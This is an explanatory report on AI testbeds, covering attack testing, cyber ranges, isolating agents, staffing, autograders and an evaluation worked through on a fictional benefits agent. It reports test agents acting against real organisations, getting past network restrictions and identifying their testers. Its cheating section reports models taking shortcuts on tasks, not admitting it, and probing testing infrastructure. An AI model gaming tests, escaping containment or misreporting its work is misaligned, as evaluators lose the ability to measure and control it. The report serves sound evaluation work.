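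Unlike AITE, which measures how well a model performs on ordinary data, Mjölnir measures how badly it performs when someone interferes with it. Users upload a model, run a variety of attacks on it and watch the effects, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely and to expose sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise. Users can compare models to see which is more robust and by how much.

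Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand from the weather. Its staff upload both and tamper slightly with the temperature readings. One model's forecast shifts by 2% and the other's by 30%. The utility might well choose the steadier model even if the other is a little more accurate on clean data, because a bad forecast could leave it short of power.

The department describes the attacks only in general terms, but a catalogue by NIST (2025) covers the main types. In a privacy attack, someone queries a model to reconstruct its training data or to find out whether the data included a particular record, such as one customer's electricity use. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the model or its training data, sometimes by planting a backdoor that has no effect until a certain input appears. A facility that receives a finished model can't rule out a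 backdoor by testing, because testers can try many inputs and still miss the one that triggers it.

Mjölnir's users run the tests themselves, which suits a utility deciding what to buy or a vendor looking for weaknesses to fix, but makes the results weaker evidence for anyone else. A vendor could test ten versions and show customers only the best report, so a customer should ask how many tests the vendor ran or, better, repeat them. Users must also upload the model, so a utility that rents one over the internet, and has no file to upload, needs the vendor's help.

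Stormbreaker, the extension for language models and agents, departs further from AITE's approach. The U.S. Department of Energy objects that traditional benchmarks change only the model, even though an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker's users can keep the model fixed and vary one or more of those other parts in a controlled experiment. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. For example, a grid operator might find that an agent handles one faulty sensor well but makes dangerous mistakes with three.

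The department's objection is fair for a company about to deploy an agent in a particular control room. But a buyer choosing among twenty models needs a test like AITE's. If each model had its own instructions and tools, the buyer couldn't tell whether the top scorer was a better model or had a better set-up.

### What access to the model allows

Mjölnir tests the model itself on the laboratory's platform. Developers of the most capable closed models are usually less willing to hand over their weights, so much testing is done through a *remote interface*, where the tester sends prompts over the internet and the developer's servers return the answers. This is cheap and quick to set up. It also suits tests of the finished system, including its filters, because testers use much the same product as the public.

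A remote interface is less suited to measuring what a model could do in the worst case, because the model may refuse to try. The developer can also see the questions and could change the model between runs, so the testers need written promises about both.

Testers can avoid refusals by using versions with safeguards removed, like those that developers supply to CAISI. UK AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, can switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The results then apply to an attacker who has got round the filters, and may be a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do. Testing the public version too is worthwhile because the gap between the two scores roughly measures how much the safeguards help.

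Staff can do the most kinds of testing when they have the model's *weights on site*. They can run the model on machines with no outside connection, ask it classified questions and keep an exact copy to retest a year later. They can also train it further to see whether its safeguards are easy to remove, or study the calculations inside it. But they must own or borrow powerful computers and protect the weights from theft. A new testbed could practise on a model with public weights, which needs nobody's permission, before negotiating for anything more sensitive.

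### Simulated networks

An agent also needs something to act on. For an office assistant, testers might invent a company and fill its inboxes and shared folders. UK AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for an agent to attack. It uses them because a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across several machines, and shorter exercises test skills one at a time.

In one range, "The Last Ones", the agent attacks a company's network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A second range, "Cooling Tower",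 focuses on the technology that controls physical equipment.

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and, unlike "The Last Ones", no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models have solved it, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

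| Range | Model | Complete solutions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
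| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

Testers must record exactly which version of a model they tested, because versions can perform differently. The newer version of Mythos Preview found six solutions, up from three for the earlier one. With only ten attempts, that rise could be partly luck, but the newer version also finished a range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

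UK AISI acknowledged that the ranges behind its April results lacked the active defenders and defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. "Zero Energy" addresses some of this concern with stronger controls. But it still had no security team watching, according to Thesis9, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

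Realism makes errors like that one more likely, because a simulated company has many more parts than a quiz, and a mistake in any of them can make the task easier or harder than its designers intended. Realism also makes failures harder to interpret. "Cooling Tower" was meant to test skill with industrial equipment, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle that equipment.

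Ranges also quickly become too easy for new models. UK AISI reported the first complete solution of "The Last Ones" in April, and by 1 December two models had beaten its hardest range. It plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response. Human defenders would make the exercise more realistic, but they tire and learn between attacks, so later models would face a different test. Automated defenders would treat every model alike but may be easier to fool. A sensible compromise would be to compare models using automated defenders and occasionally use human teams to check whether the comparisons hold against people.

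The environment can also reveal who the testers are. In April the AI Security Institute described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a *sandbox*, an isolated space for running software. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This threatens confidentiality and may also distort results, because a model may behave differently when it can identify its testers.

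### Realism against isolation

In July 2026, some AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though the institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and changed its practice before resuming most of its testing that autumn, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

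Everyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities has to decide whether to give the agent internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so an agent without it may look less capable than it is, but an agent with it may affect people outside the test. This conflict is most serious in the tests from which a government learns most, because those use a very capable model with its filters off.

UK AISI's cyber ranges used to have internet access by default, but staff must now justify it for a test. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to limit an agent's permissions and give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. UK AISI similarly holds that containment should not depend on the model complying with restrictions. That seems right, particularly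 when testers have asked the developer to remove some safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its own agents had got past network restrictions and compromised outside services. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts who think the most capable models may need *air-gapped* testing, on machines with no connection to any outside network. By October, OpenAI had decided to cut off internet access for frontier models during training as well, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

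An air gap is the safest choice, but it requires having the model's weights on site. A model that runs on the developer's servers needs a connection to the test. Staff can limit this connection by placing the scaffold between the model and the simulated network. The scaffold then passes text back and forth, while the network has no route out. This is less secure than an air gap because an agent might find a flaw in the scaffold. A facility that expects to test the most dangerous models should negotiate for the weights early, even if it begins with remote access.

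An isolated test can keep some realism. Staff can download the common software tools an agent needs beforehand and store copies inside the range. They can also build fake websites and email accounts for the agent to find. These substitutes take work and will never include everything on the real internet, so the test may still underestimate what a model can do. For most decisions before deployment, risking an underestimate is better than risking harm to outsiders, provided the report says that the agent had no internet access.

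If a test needs a live connection, staff can run it a few times with a short list of permitted sites and a person watching who can stop it. The Australian guidance also tells operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures, which a new facility can do with a harmless agent before the first dangerous model arrives.

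## Hiring and organising the expert staff

A testbed needs people to build its ranges, watch its live runs and judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. Few people can do this work well, and AI companies compete for many of them. A founder has to decide which jobs to fill permanently, which experts to borrow, and how much work to automate.

### The jobs

| Job | What the person does | What goes wrong if nobody does it |
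|---|---|---|
| Subject expert | Explains what real harm or success looks like | Testers count fluent but useless advice as dangerous, or overlook a short hint that solves the hardest step |
| Test designer or statistician | Chooses the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring rule | Testers mistake a few lucky runs for a better model |
| Environment engineer | Builds and repairs the servers, scaffolds and logs | A crashed server looks like a weak model |
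| Elicitation specialist | Tries different instructions, tools and scaffolds | The report underestimates what a determined attacker could get from the model |
| Security officer | Protects weights and test data, and watches dangerous runs | Someone steals a model, or an agent reaches real people |
| Writer for decision-makers | Turns results into advice that an official can use | A minister reads "three runs in ten succeeded" as "70% safe" |

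*Elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, is probably the easiest job to leave out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has costed CAISI's work, notes that testers have to experiment to find the most effective scaffold.

A larger facility also needs someone to decide what the specialists work on. According to an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute hires technical programme managers to turn vague research questions into plans with milestones and to recommend stopping work that is not making progress.

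Founders can easily underestimate how many other staff the specialists need. The Institute for Progress assumes six to ten technical staff for each person in leadership, operations and other support, and considers this in line with UK AISI. But UK AISI has about 200 staff, of whom a little over 100 are technical, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026. Part of the gap arises because the other staff include policy and national security teams, which the Institute for Progress counts separately. Still, if a founder hires ten researchers and one administrator, the researchers will probably have to do a lot of administration.

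### How the mandate decides the mix

Huang wanted her testbed to employ ethicists, economists, lawyers and anthropologists alongside the computer scientists and engineers. In one of her examples, Amazon tested a hiring algorithm trained on a decade of its own hiring data, and the algorithm marked down applications containing the word "women's". An employment lawyer would have more reason to look for that fault than a specialist in computer intrusion, and an economist could estimate how many applicants it affected.

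UK AISI's staffing reflects different concerns. The AI Security Institute's *About* lists research areas that include cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, and AI systems' ability to evade human control. The institute's technical staff come from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, and some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community. But it also studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can adapt to AI, and an anthropologist could contribute to both.

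The two lists differ mainly because the facilities inform different decisions. Huang's testbed would help an agency decide whether to use a model on the public, so its staff must recognise unfair treatment, while UK AISI informs governments about the risks of advanced models and needs staff who can recognise a workable attack. A founder can start by listing the decisions the testbed will inform, then hire at least one person who can spot a wrong answer to each.

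Huang also wanted an interdisciplinary team to decide case by case how to evaluate each model. That is reasonable for a handful of government systems a year but hard to sustain for dozens of models, since every test would have to wait for the team to meet. It would take less time to consult the wider group only when designing a type of test and when a result is surprising. However, the permanent staff may miss harms outside their expertise because they don't recognise the results as surprising.

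### Staffing in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff far more than most civil servants. Its August advert gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000, including a base salary and a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so nearly half the pay is an allowance that earns no employer pension contribution. The institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* offers £44,620 for a non-technical post. A senior specialist could earn more than the institute's director, whose advertised pay starts at £100,000.

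CAISI, the American centre, is much smaller than the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The institute has about 200 people in London, which implies fewer than 70 at CAISI. CAISI's technical staff are widely considered among the strongest in Washington, but an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November noted that people had left the centre. In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, which could take away more of the centre's experience.

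The centre doesn't seem to be replacing these people quickly. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, lists six teams, including cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security, none of which was hiring. The centre also requires employees to be US citizens. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. This gives it a much larger pool to recruit from.

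The US government has tried to recruit technologists centrally through the Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025 to place early-career engineers in agencies for two years. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government that year. The programme aimed for a first cohort of 1,000, possibly by the end of March. In May it had made up to 200 hires, but only 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 60 were at work in June and about 500 by 17 November.

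Central recruitment can work, but it took nearly a year to reach half its target, and it may not supply the people a testbed lacks most. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, the programme concentrates on modernising government computer systems and does not explicitly list AI evaluation among its projects. The pay is $150,000 to $200,000, but a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the experience usual at that grade. A new graduate could become a good environment engineer, but is less likely to know which step of a biological protocol most amateurs get wrong.

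### Ways to find scarce experts

*Permanent posts* help a testbed retain knowledge, but filling them is slow. Ordinary US federal hiring takes about 100 days, whereas the AI specialists UK AISI wants usually expect to start within a week of applying. In 2024, UK AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission approved a whole class of technical appointments without open competition. In return, UK AISI had to stay within set types of role, hold technical and behavioural interviews, and report on its use of the scheme. The commission publishes the more senior exceptions and raised the allowance as it gained confidence in the institute. Another testbed could copy this arrangement, although such exceptions provide specialists only for a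 fixed period.

Security clearance adds to the delay caused by hiring rules. A US clearance typically takes two to six months or more. An engineer on a two-year term who waits six months for clearance after starting can do no classified work for a quarter of the term. The Institute for Law & AI recommends interim clearances, which let people begin while the full check continues, and thinks agencies may overestimate the risk that someone will later fail that check. A testbed can also give new staff unclassified work while they wait. In Britain, the obstacle is residence, because the August advert for UK AISI's cyber team asks for clearance that normally requires five years in the country. The institute may therefore be able to hire a researcher from abroad, but not for that team.

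*Secondment*, in which another employer lends a member of staff, brings in current knowledge of how companies build models, but also the worst conflicts of interest. The Tech Force recruits managers from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the Justice Department has approved a plan to let them keep deferred pay, such as shares they will receive later. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) had already raised the question of how these managers could work for the government without a conflict.

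Barring a testbed manager from tests of her own employer's models would not be enough, because if she owns shares in one of five leading developers, a harsh report on any of the other four may also make her richer. She could safely help to build a simulated network before anyone knows which models will be tested on it, but she should not grade answers or edit reports. Someone who has left the company and sold the shares poses fewer problems, but may still have friends there or hope to return. Such a background can also cause political trouble. CAISI lost its director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

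*Borrowing from national laboratories* brings in people who already have clearances, some of whom know weapons or power systems well. They will still have work to do for their laboratory, so a testbed needs a written agreement on how quickly it can call on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department, partly because it could recruit AI specialists more flexibly than the department can. The centre could help within a few years, but that would be too late for a testbed opening next spring.

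*Contractors* suit occasional needs, such as a month of advice on industrial control systems. The Institute for Progress budgets contracts and grants at 10% of staff and overhead costs. Contractors may also work for the developers, so the testbed should ask for a list of their clients. The testbed loses their knowledge when they leave unless the contract requires them to document how they built a test and why they chose its scoring rule.

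Military test organisations have faced similar problems. Jacob Martinez of the US Air Force's 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron told a 2022 workshop that industry paid AI experts more than he could (National Academies, *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions*, 2023). He suggested offering training posts and paid internships lasting two or three years. The unit would gain recent academic knowledge, and the interns would get an education. This could also work for a testbed if it has enough senior staff to teach the interns and staggers their terms so that they don't all leave at once.

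Another speaker, Marshall Kendrick, said that a unit funded by test fees needs a contract before it can hire anyone, so it can't prepare for a problem that no customer has yet paid it to solve. A testbed that charges developers should therefore have separate funding for its core staff.

The squadrons had experts on aircraft and weapons, but many Air Force testers were unfamiliar with standard measures of AI performance. A new AI institute is more likely to have the opposite shortage, with plenty of people who understand the measures but too few who understand the aircraft.

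Testbeds have trouble keeping staff however they recruit them. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Until something like it passes, a testbed with many staff on two-year terms should overlap those terms so each person works beside a successor for a few months.

### How far automation can replace experts

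Software already does much of the routine work. A script can start a fresh copy of the water utility's server, run an agent fifty times and check whether it printed the hidden file's contents, so no expert needs to grade the result. In 2022, the Defense Department's AI office was working on a "factory" of tools that would let non-experts test an unfamiliar model.

Automation saves less effort on designing tests. The Institute for Progress expects most evaluations to last many years before they need major updates, so a facility could hire many engineers at first and move them to other work later. This estimate looks optimistic for cyber tests, because models quickly beat UK AISI's cyber ranges in 2026. Testbeds in fast-moving fields will probably need to keep the engineers who build their tests.

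Grading written answers is harder to automate because there may be no single correct answer. Testers increasingly use another model, known as an *autograder*, which takes the question, the answer and a marking guide and returns a score. To find out whether to trust the autograder, testers need people to grade some of the same answers.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers on how to attack a water utility. Two engineers independently mark each answer as workable or not, without seeing the autograder's marks. The testers first compare the engineers' marks with each other. If the engineers often disagree, the marking guide is probably unclear, and the testers cannot show that any autograder is right. After settling their differences, the engineers agree that 20 answers are workable and 180 are not.

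The autograder finds 16 of the 20 workable answers and wrongly marks 9 of the others as workable. It therefore agrees with the engineers on 187 of the 200 answers, or 93.5%, but an autograder that called every answer unworkable would agree on 90%. Statisticians often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. Here chance agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.68, compared with zero for an autograder that calls every answer unworkable.

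The two kinds of error also need separate attention, since this autograder misses a fifth of the dangerous answers. Suppose it flags 350 of 1,000 answers from a new model. If it still misses 20% of workable answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 400 of the answers are workable. But the estimate of its miss rate rests on only 20 answers, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, and the number of workable answers anywhere from about 350 to 560. The engineers could narrow this range by grading more answers that are likely to be workable.

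In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a statistical framework that can assess the reliability of models used as graders while also answering an evaluation's main research question, according to its *Science of Evaluations*. Doing both together is sensible, because uncertainty about the grader should increase the uncertainty about the model it grades.

Checking an autograder on one model's answers may not show how well it grades the next model's, because it may favour long answers or a style like its own, and the new model might write that way. The engineers should therefore grade a fresh sample whenever the testers change the autograder, the marking guide or the kind of model under test. Testers should also avoid using a developer's model to grade that developer's products, and for classified answers they need an autograder that runs on their own machines.

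Even a well-checked autograder only applies a standard that people have set. People must decide whether advice counts as dangerous if it saves an expert an hour, or only if it lets a beginner succeed. They must also review odd results. At the Air Force workshop, Dave Coppler of the 46th Test Squadron suggested that an algorithm that behaves unexpectedly may have found a better way to do the job. An autograder could mark a new and effective attack as a failure because the people who wrote the marking guide had not thought of it. The subject experts should therefore read some of the answers that the autograder rejects, as well as those it flags.

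## Testing one model, from submission to report

Suppose a benefits agency receives 4,000 claims for disability benefit a week, and its caseworkers spend much of their time deciding which to open first. A software vendor offers an agent to do the sorting. The agent reads each form and the attached letters, then puts the claim in one of three queues: urgent, ready for a decision, or missing evidence. It also drafts letters asking for whatever is missing. It can't approve or refuse a claim, but someone whose urgent case goes into the wrong queue may wait weeks for money. The agency asks a testbed to examine the agent before it handles real claims. (This example and its numbers are fictional.)

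| Step | What the testers start with | What they produce | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information packet | Answers from the agency and the vendor | A description exact enough to rebuild the agent | Two readers would set up different agents |
| Decision statement | The packet and a talk with the responsible official | A few sentences giving the options and the date | No possible result would change what the agency does |
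| Test plan | The packet and the decision | Tasks, settings and scoring rules | The tests measure whatever is easiest to score |
| Trial runs | A handful of tasks | A working set-up | Scores are far from those the developer reports |
| Elicitation | Practice tasks | The final set-up and a record of everything tried | Practice scores are far above the final ones |
| Main runs | The final set-up and unseen tasks | Scores and full records | Answers to the same tasks drift over time |
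| Review of run records | The records | Corrected scores and a list of faults | Nobody can explain why a run failed |
| Developer's reply | A draft report | Corrections and a written response | Conclusions soften without new evidence |
| Final report | All of the above | Advice and its limits | Readers can't tell what the testers left out |

### The packet and the decision

Huang wanted agencies to submit an *information packet* with every model. Her list covers the model's purpose, type and designer, the data behind it and where they came from, the people it affects, and any proxies used to measure success. The proxy matters a lot here because the vendor counts a claim as correctly sorted if the agent agrees with the caseworker who originally handled it. If caseworkers used to send handwritten forms to the missing-evidence queue out of habit, an agent that does the same is still scored as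 correct. The testers therefore ask two experienced caseworkers to sort the test claims again without seeing the original choices.

The vendor rents its model from a large AI company and can't say exactly what data went into it. The testers can accept "unknown" as an answer to that question, because they will observe the agent's behaviour anyway. They need full answers to four questions that Huang's list, written before such agents were common, does not spell out:

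- Which exact version of the model does the agent use, from which provider and with what settings? Providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is guidance from a group of ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union.
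- What does the scaffold do, and what are the agent's standing instructions, word for word?
- Which tools can the agent use, and with what permissions? This one can open the agency's case database, which also holds bank details.
- Which safeguards are on, and who can turn them off?

If the vendor can't name the version, the testers should return the packet, because nobody would know later which version of the agent the report describes. A new testbed doesn't have to design its own form from scratch, because NIST is drafting lists of fields for documenting models and datasets.

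Next, the testers find out what the agency will do with the results. The official in charge has three options: let the agent sort claims alone from 1 March, let it suggest a queue for a caseworker to confirm, or turn it down. The decision statement lists these options and the result that would rule out the first. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customised tests, also begins with the organisation's objectives. According to a commentary on the draft in Corporate Compliance Insights, this order matters because an organisation can become very good at proving it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

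That nearly happens here, because the agency first asks only how accurately the agent sorts. When the official learns from the packet that the agent can open bank details, she also asks whether someone could misuse it to redirect a payment.

### The test plan

For the sorting question, the agency supplies 1,200 old claims with the names and addresses changed. The UK government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests further tests, including audits for bias and checks that an AI system defers to a person when it reaches its limits. The testers prepare 150 pairs of claims, identical except that one is typed and the other handwritten. They also write 40 claims that the agent should pass straight to a person, such as one from a claimant who seems to be in danger at home. For the misuse question, they build a copy of the case system with fictional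 bank accounts and plan 20 runs in which they tell the agent to change one of the accounts.

The testers must also choose what to keep constant. The International Network recommends always scoring answers the same way, but lets the prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. If the agency were comparing agents from three vendors, it would use the same claims and marking guide for all of them, but let each vendor keep its own instructions, because it would be buying the agent with those instructions.

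A script can check whether the agent chose the right queue, but not whether a worried claimant would understand its letter. The network's guidance warns that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. These testers have no time to assess the letters properly, so they leave them out and make a note to report the omission.

The same guidance recommends *preregistration*, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before work on the model begins. Writing the report with blanks for the numbers quickly shows whether anyone would know what to do with the results. Preregistration also makes it harder to drop a test later because its results are embarrassing.

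### Trial runs and elicitation

The testers divide the 1,200 claims into three groups: 5 for a first look at the agent, 295 for practice and 900 for the final score. The network suggests using 70–80% of the items for practice as a starting point, but says the number of items matters more than the percentage. Here, 295 claims are enough. Nobody may look at the final 900 during practice, because the testers might then adjust the agent to those particular claims, and it would do worse on new ones.

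In the first trial, the agent sends all five claims to the missing-evidence queue. The records show that its document reader returned blank pages because the copied system lacked the software the agency uses to read scans. Fixing the fault before continuing takes an hour and avoids 900 useless runs.

The misuse question shows why elicitation is important. The agent refuses to change the bank account in all of the first 20 runs. If the testers stopped there, they would report that the agent was safe. Instead, they obtain a version with the safeguards off, write clearer instructions and repair a tool that the agent had been using wrongly. The agent now changes the account in 6 of 20 runs.

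Elicitation can also make a large difference in practice. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. The UK institute's July 2025 protocol is a checklist. Testers start by recording a baseline, choosing how to analyse the results and running a small pilot. They then fix glaring failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and work through the known prompting techniques, such as asking it to reason step by step. They report the changes that didn't help as well as those that did. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, so two careful teams could still get different results.

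The right amount of effort for the testers also depends on who might misuse the model. The benefits agency is more likely to face a dishonest employee who spends an afternoon trying than a foreign intelligence service.

METR's guidelines (2024) sort failures into three kinds to help testers decide which to fix. A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that works everywhere, such as a bug that cuts off the agent's instructions. Testers should correct these even during the final runs. A *real* failure has no obvious fix. For example, the agent may misunderstand a complicated medical letter. Testers try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks, then accept those that remain. A *trade-off* is a failure whose fix may cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every page three times may run out of tokens on long files, but telling it to hurry could make it careless with short ones. Testers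 may patch trade-offs wherever they appear, or make a reasonable attempt during practice and count the rest as real.

METR designed these rules for testing dangerous capabilities, so they need some adjustment for the sorting question. If the testers improve the agent's instructions, the agency has to use the improved instructions too, or the score won't apply to the agent that claimants use. METR also warns against excluding or repeating runs in ways that lower the score, because a developer whose model may be dangerous would want a low score. Since the benefits vendor would want a high score, its testers should look out for repeats that raise it.

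Outsiders may reasonably doubt that the testers tried hard enough. METR recommends explaining every failure in the final runs, so that a third party can check whether an easy fix remained. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They can only rule out improvements they have thought of, so the declaration is better evidence if a second team tries to beat the result and can't. Testers can also try their method on a *password-locked* model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If they don't find the ability without the password, their method is too weak.

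METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation under them. Even following them perfectly would not prove that 6 runs in 20 is the most the benefits agent could manage. The agency doesn't need to know the maximum, because it should remove the agent's permission to edit bank details in any case.

### The main runs

The testers now freeze the model version, instructions, tools and settings. They run each of the 900 claims once, then repeat 100 of them nine more times to see how often the agent's answer changes. Some variation is likely even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests. More repeats would measure the variation more precisely but cost more.

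To detect whether the provider has changed the model during testing, the testers run the same 20 practice claims at the beginning, middle and end. If the answers clearly shift, the testers should usually start again, because a score that mixes two versions doesn't accurately describe either one. Each record includes the version, provider and settings, so the testers can find out which runs the change affected.

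### Reading the records

In the first count, the agent puts 810 of the 900 claims (90%) in the right queue and finds 84 of the 90 urgent ones. The agency would be pleased with these results, but nobody has yet reviewed what the agent did to produce them.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how much a score can leave out. The UK institute examined 6,390 records of nine models attempting 71 cyber tasks ten times each. One model failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by repeatedly submitting an apology as its answer, so its score didn't show whether it could have solved those tasks. Other models gave up by summarising their progress or asking the user for help.

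The benefits testers can't read 1,800 long records in full, so they have to choose which to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at suspiciously quick successes, failures on tasks that should have been easy, runs that hit a limit, and tasks on which the results vary a lot. A *scanner*, often another language model, can then search the remaining records for more examples of what the testers found. Scanners sometimes start doing the task in a record instead of reviewing the record, and people need to check a sample of their verdicts, as they do for an autograder.

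Among the quick successes, the testers find 45 urgent claims in which the agent copied the original caseworker's choice of queue from an old case note. Its instructions told it to use only the form and attachments, and new claims will have no such notes. Among the failures, they find 36 non-urgent claims whose attachments were damaged when someone copied the files. The agent sensibly sent these to the missing-evidence queue, but the script marked it wrong.

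The testers delete the notes, repair the attachments and repeat all 81 runs. This time the agent sorts 27 of the 45 urgent claims correctly and 30 of the other 36. The table shows the score the agency would have seen if the testers had noticed only some of the faults.

| Faults corrected | Claims in the right queue, of 900 | Urgent claims found, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 810 (90.0%) | 84 |
| Damaged attachments only | 840 (93.3%) | 84 |
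| Copied notes only | 792 (88.0%) | 66 |
| Both | 822 (91.3%) | 66 |

The overall score barely changes when the testers correct both faults, because one had raised it and the other had lowered it. But the agent misses 24 urgent claims, four times as many as the agency first thought.

### Cheating

Copying the notes counts as *cheating* under the definition in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AISI published in July 2026. AISI defines cheating as an action that reaches the goal by a shortcut and is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

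All five models that the institute checked in its cyber evaluations, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). More capable models did not cheat more often. The true rates may be higher, because the institute counted attempts with an automated monitor that could have missed some.

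These figures are for attempts to cheat. The institute's staff review records by hand before publishing scores, and as far as they know, no model has cheated successfully in the published results. In late 2025, CAISI searched its older records and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, while attempts were much more common. Some successes were the testers' fault. In one case, a configuration file that the agents could open contained a task's solution.

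A benefits agent won't necessarily cheat at these rates. Cyber tasks ask a model to break into computer systems, which may make it more willing to break the rules, and the wording of the instructions probably matters. The rates are a good reason to look for cheating in any agent, but testers have to measure how often the agent they are testing cheats.

Testers can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. The models in the UK study did not reliably admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. A broken task may also make a model more likely to cheat. AISI describes a task that a set-up error had made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by trying to get into the institute's testing infrastructure.

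Testers who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when estimating the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scoring it that way gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

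METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and judged the model's abilities from other benchmarks and the general trend. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating, while counting it as success gives the model credit for the shortcut. Testers don't have to choose if they can remove the shortcut and repeat the run, as they did with the caseworkers' notes, but this is harder when a model keeps finding new shortcuts.

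### The developer's reply and the report

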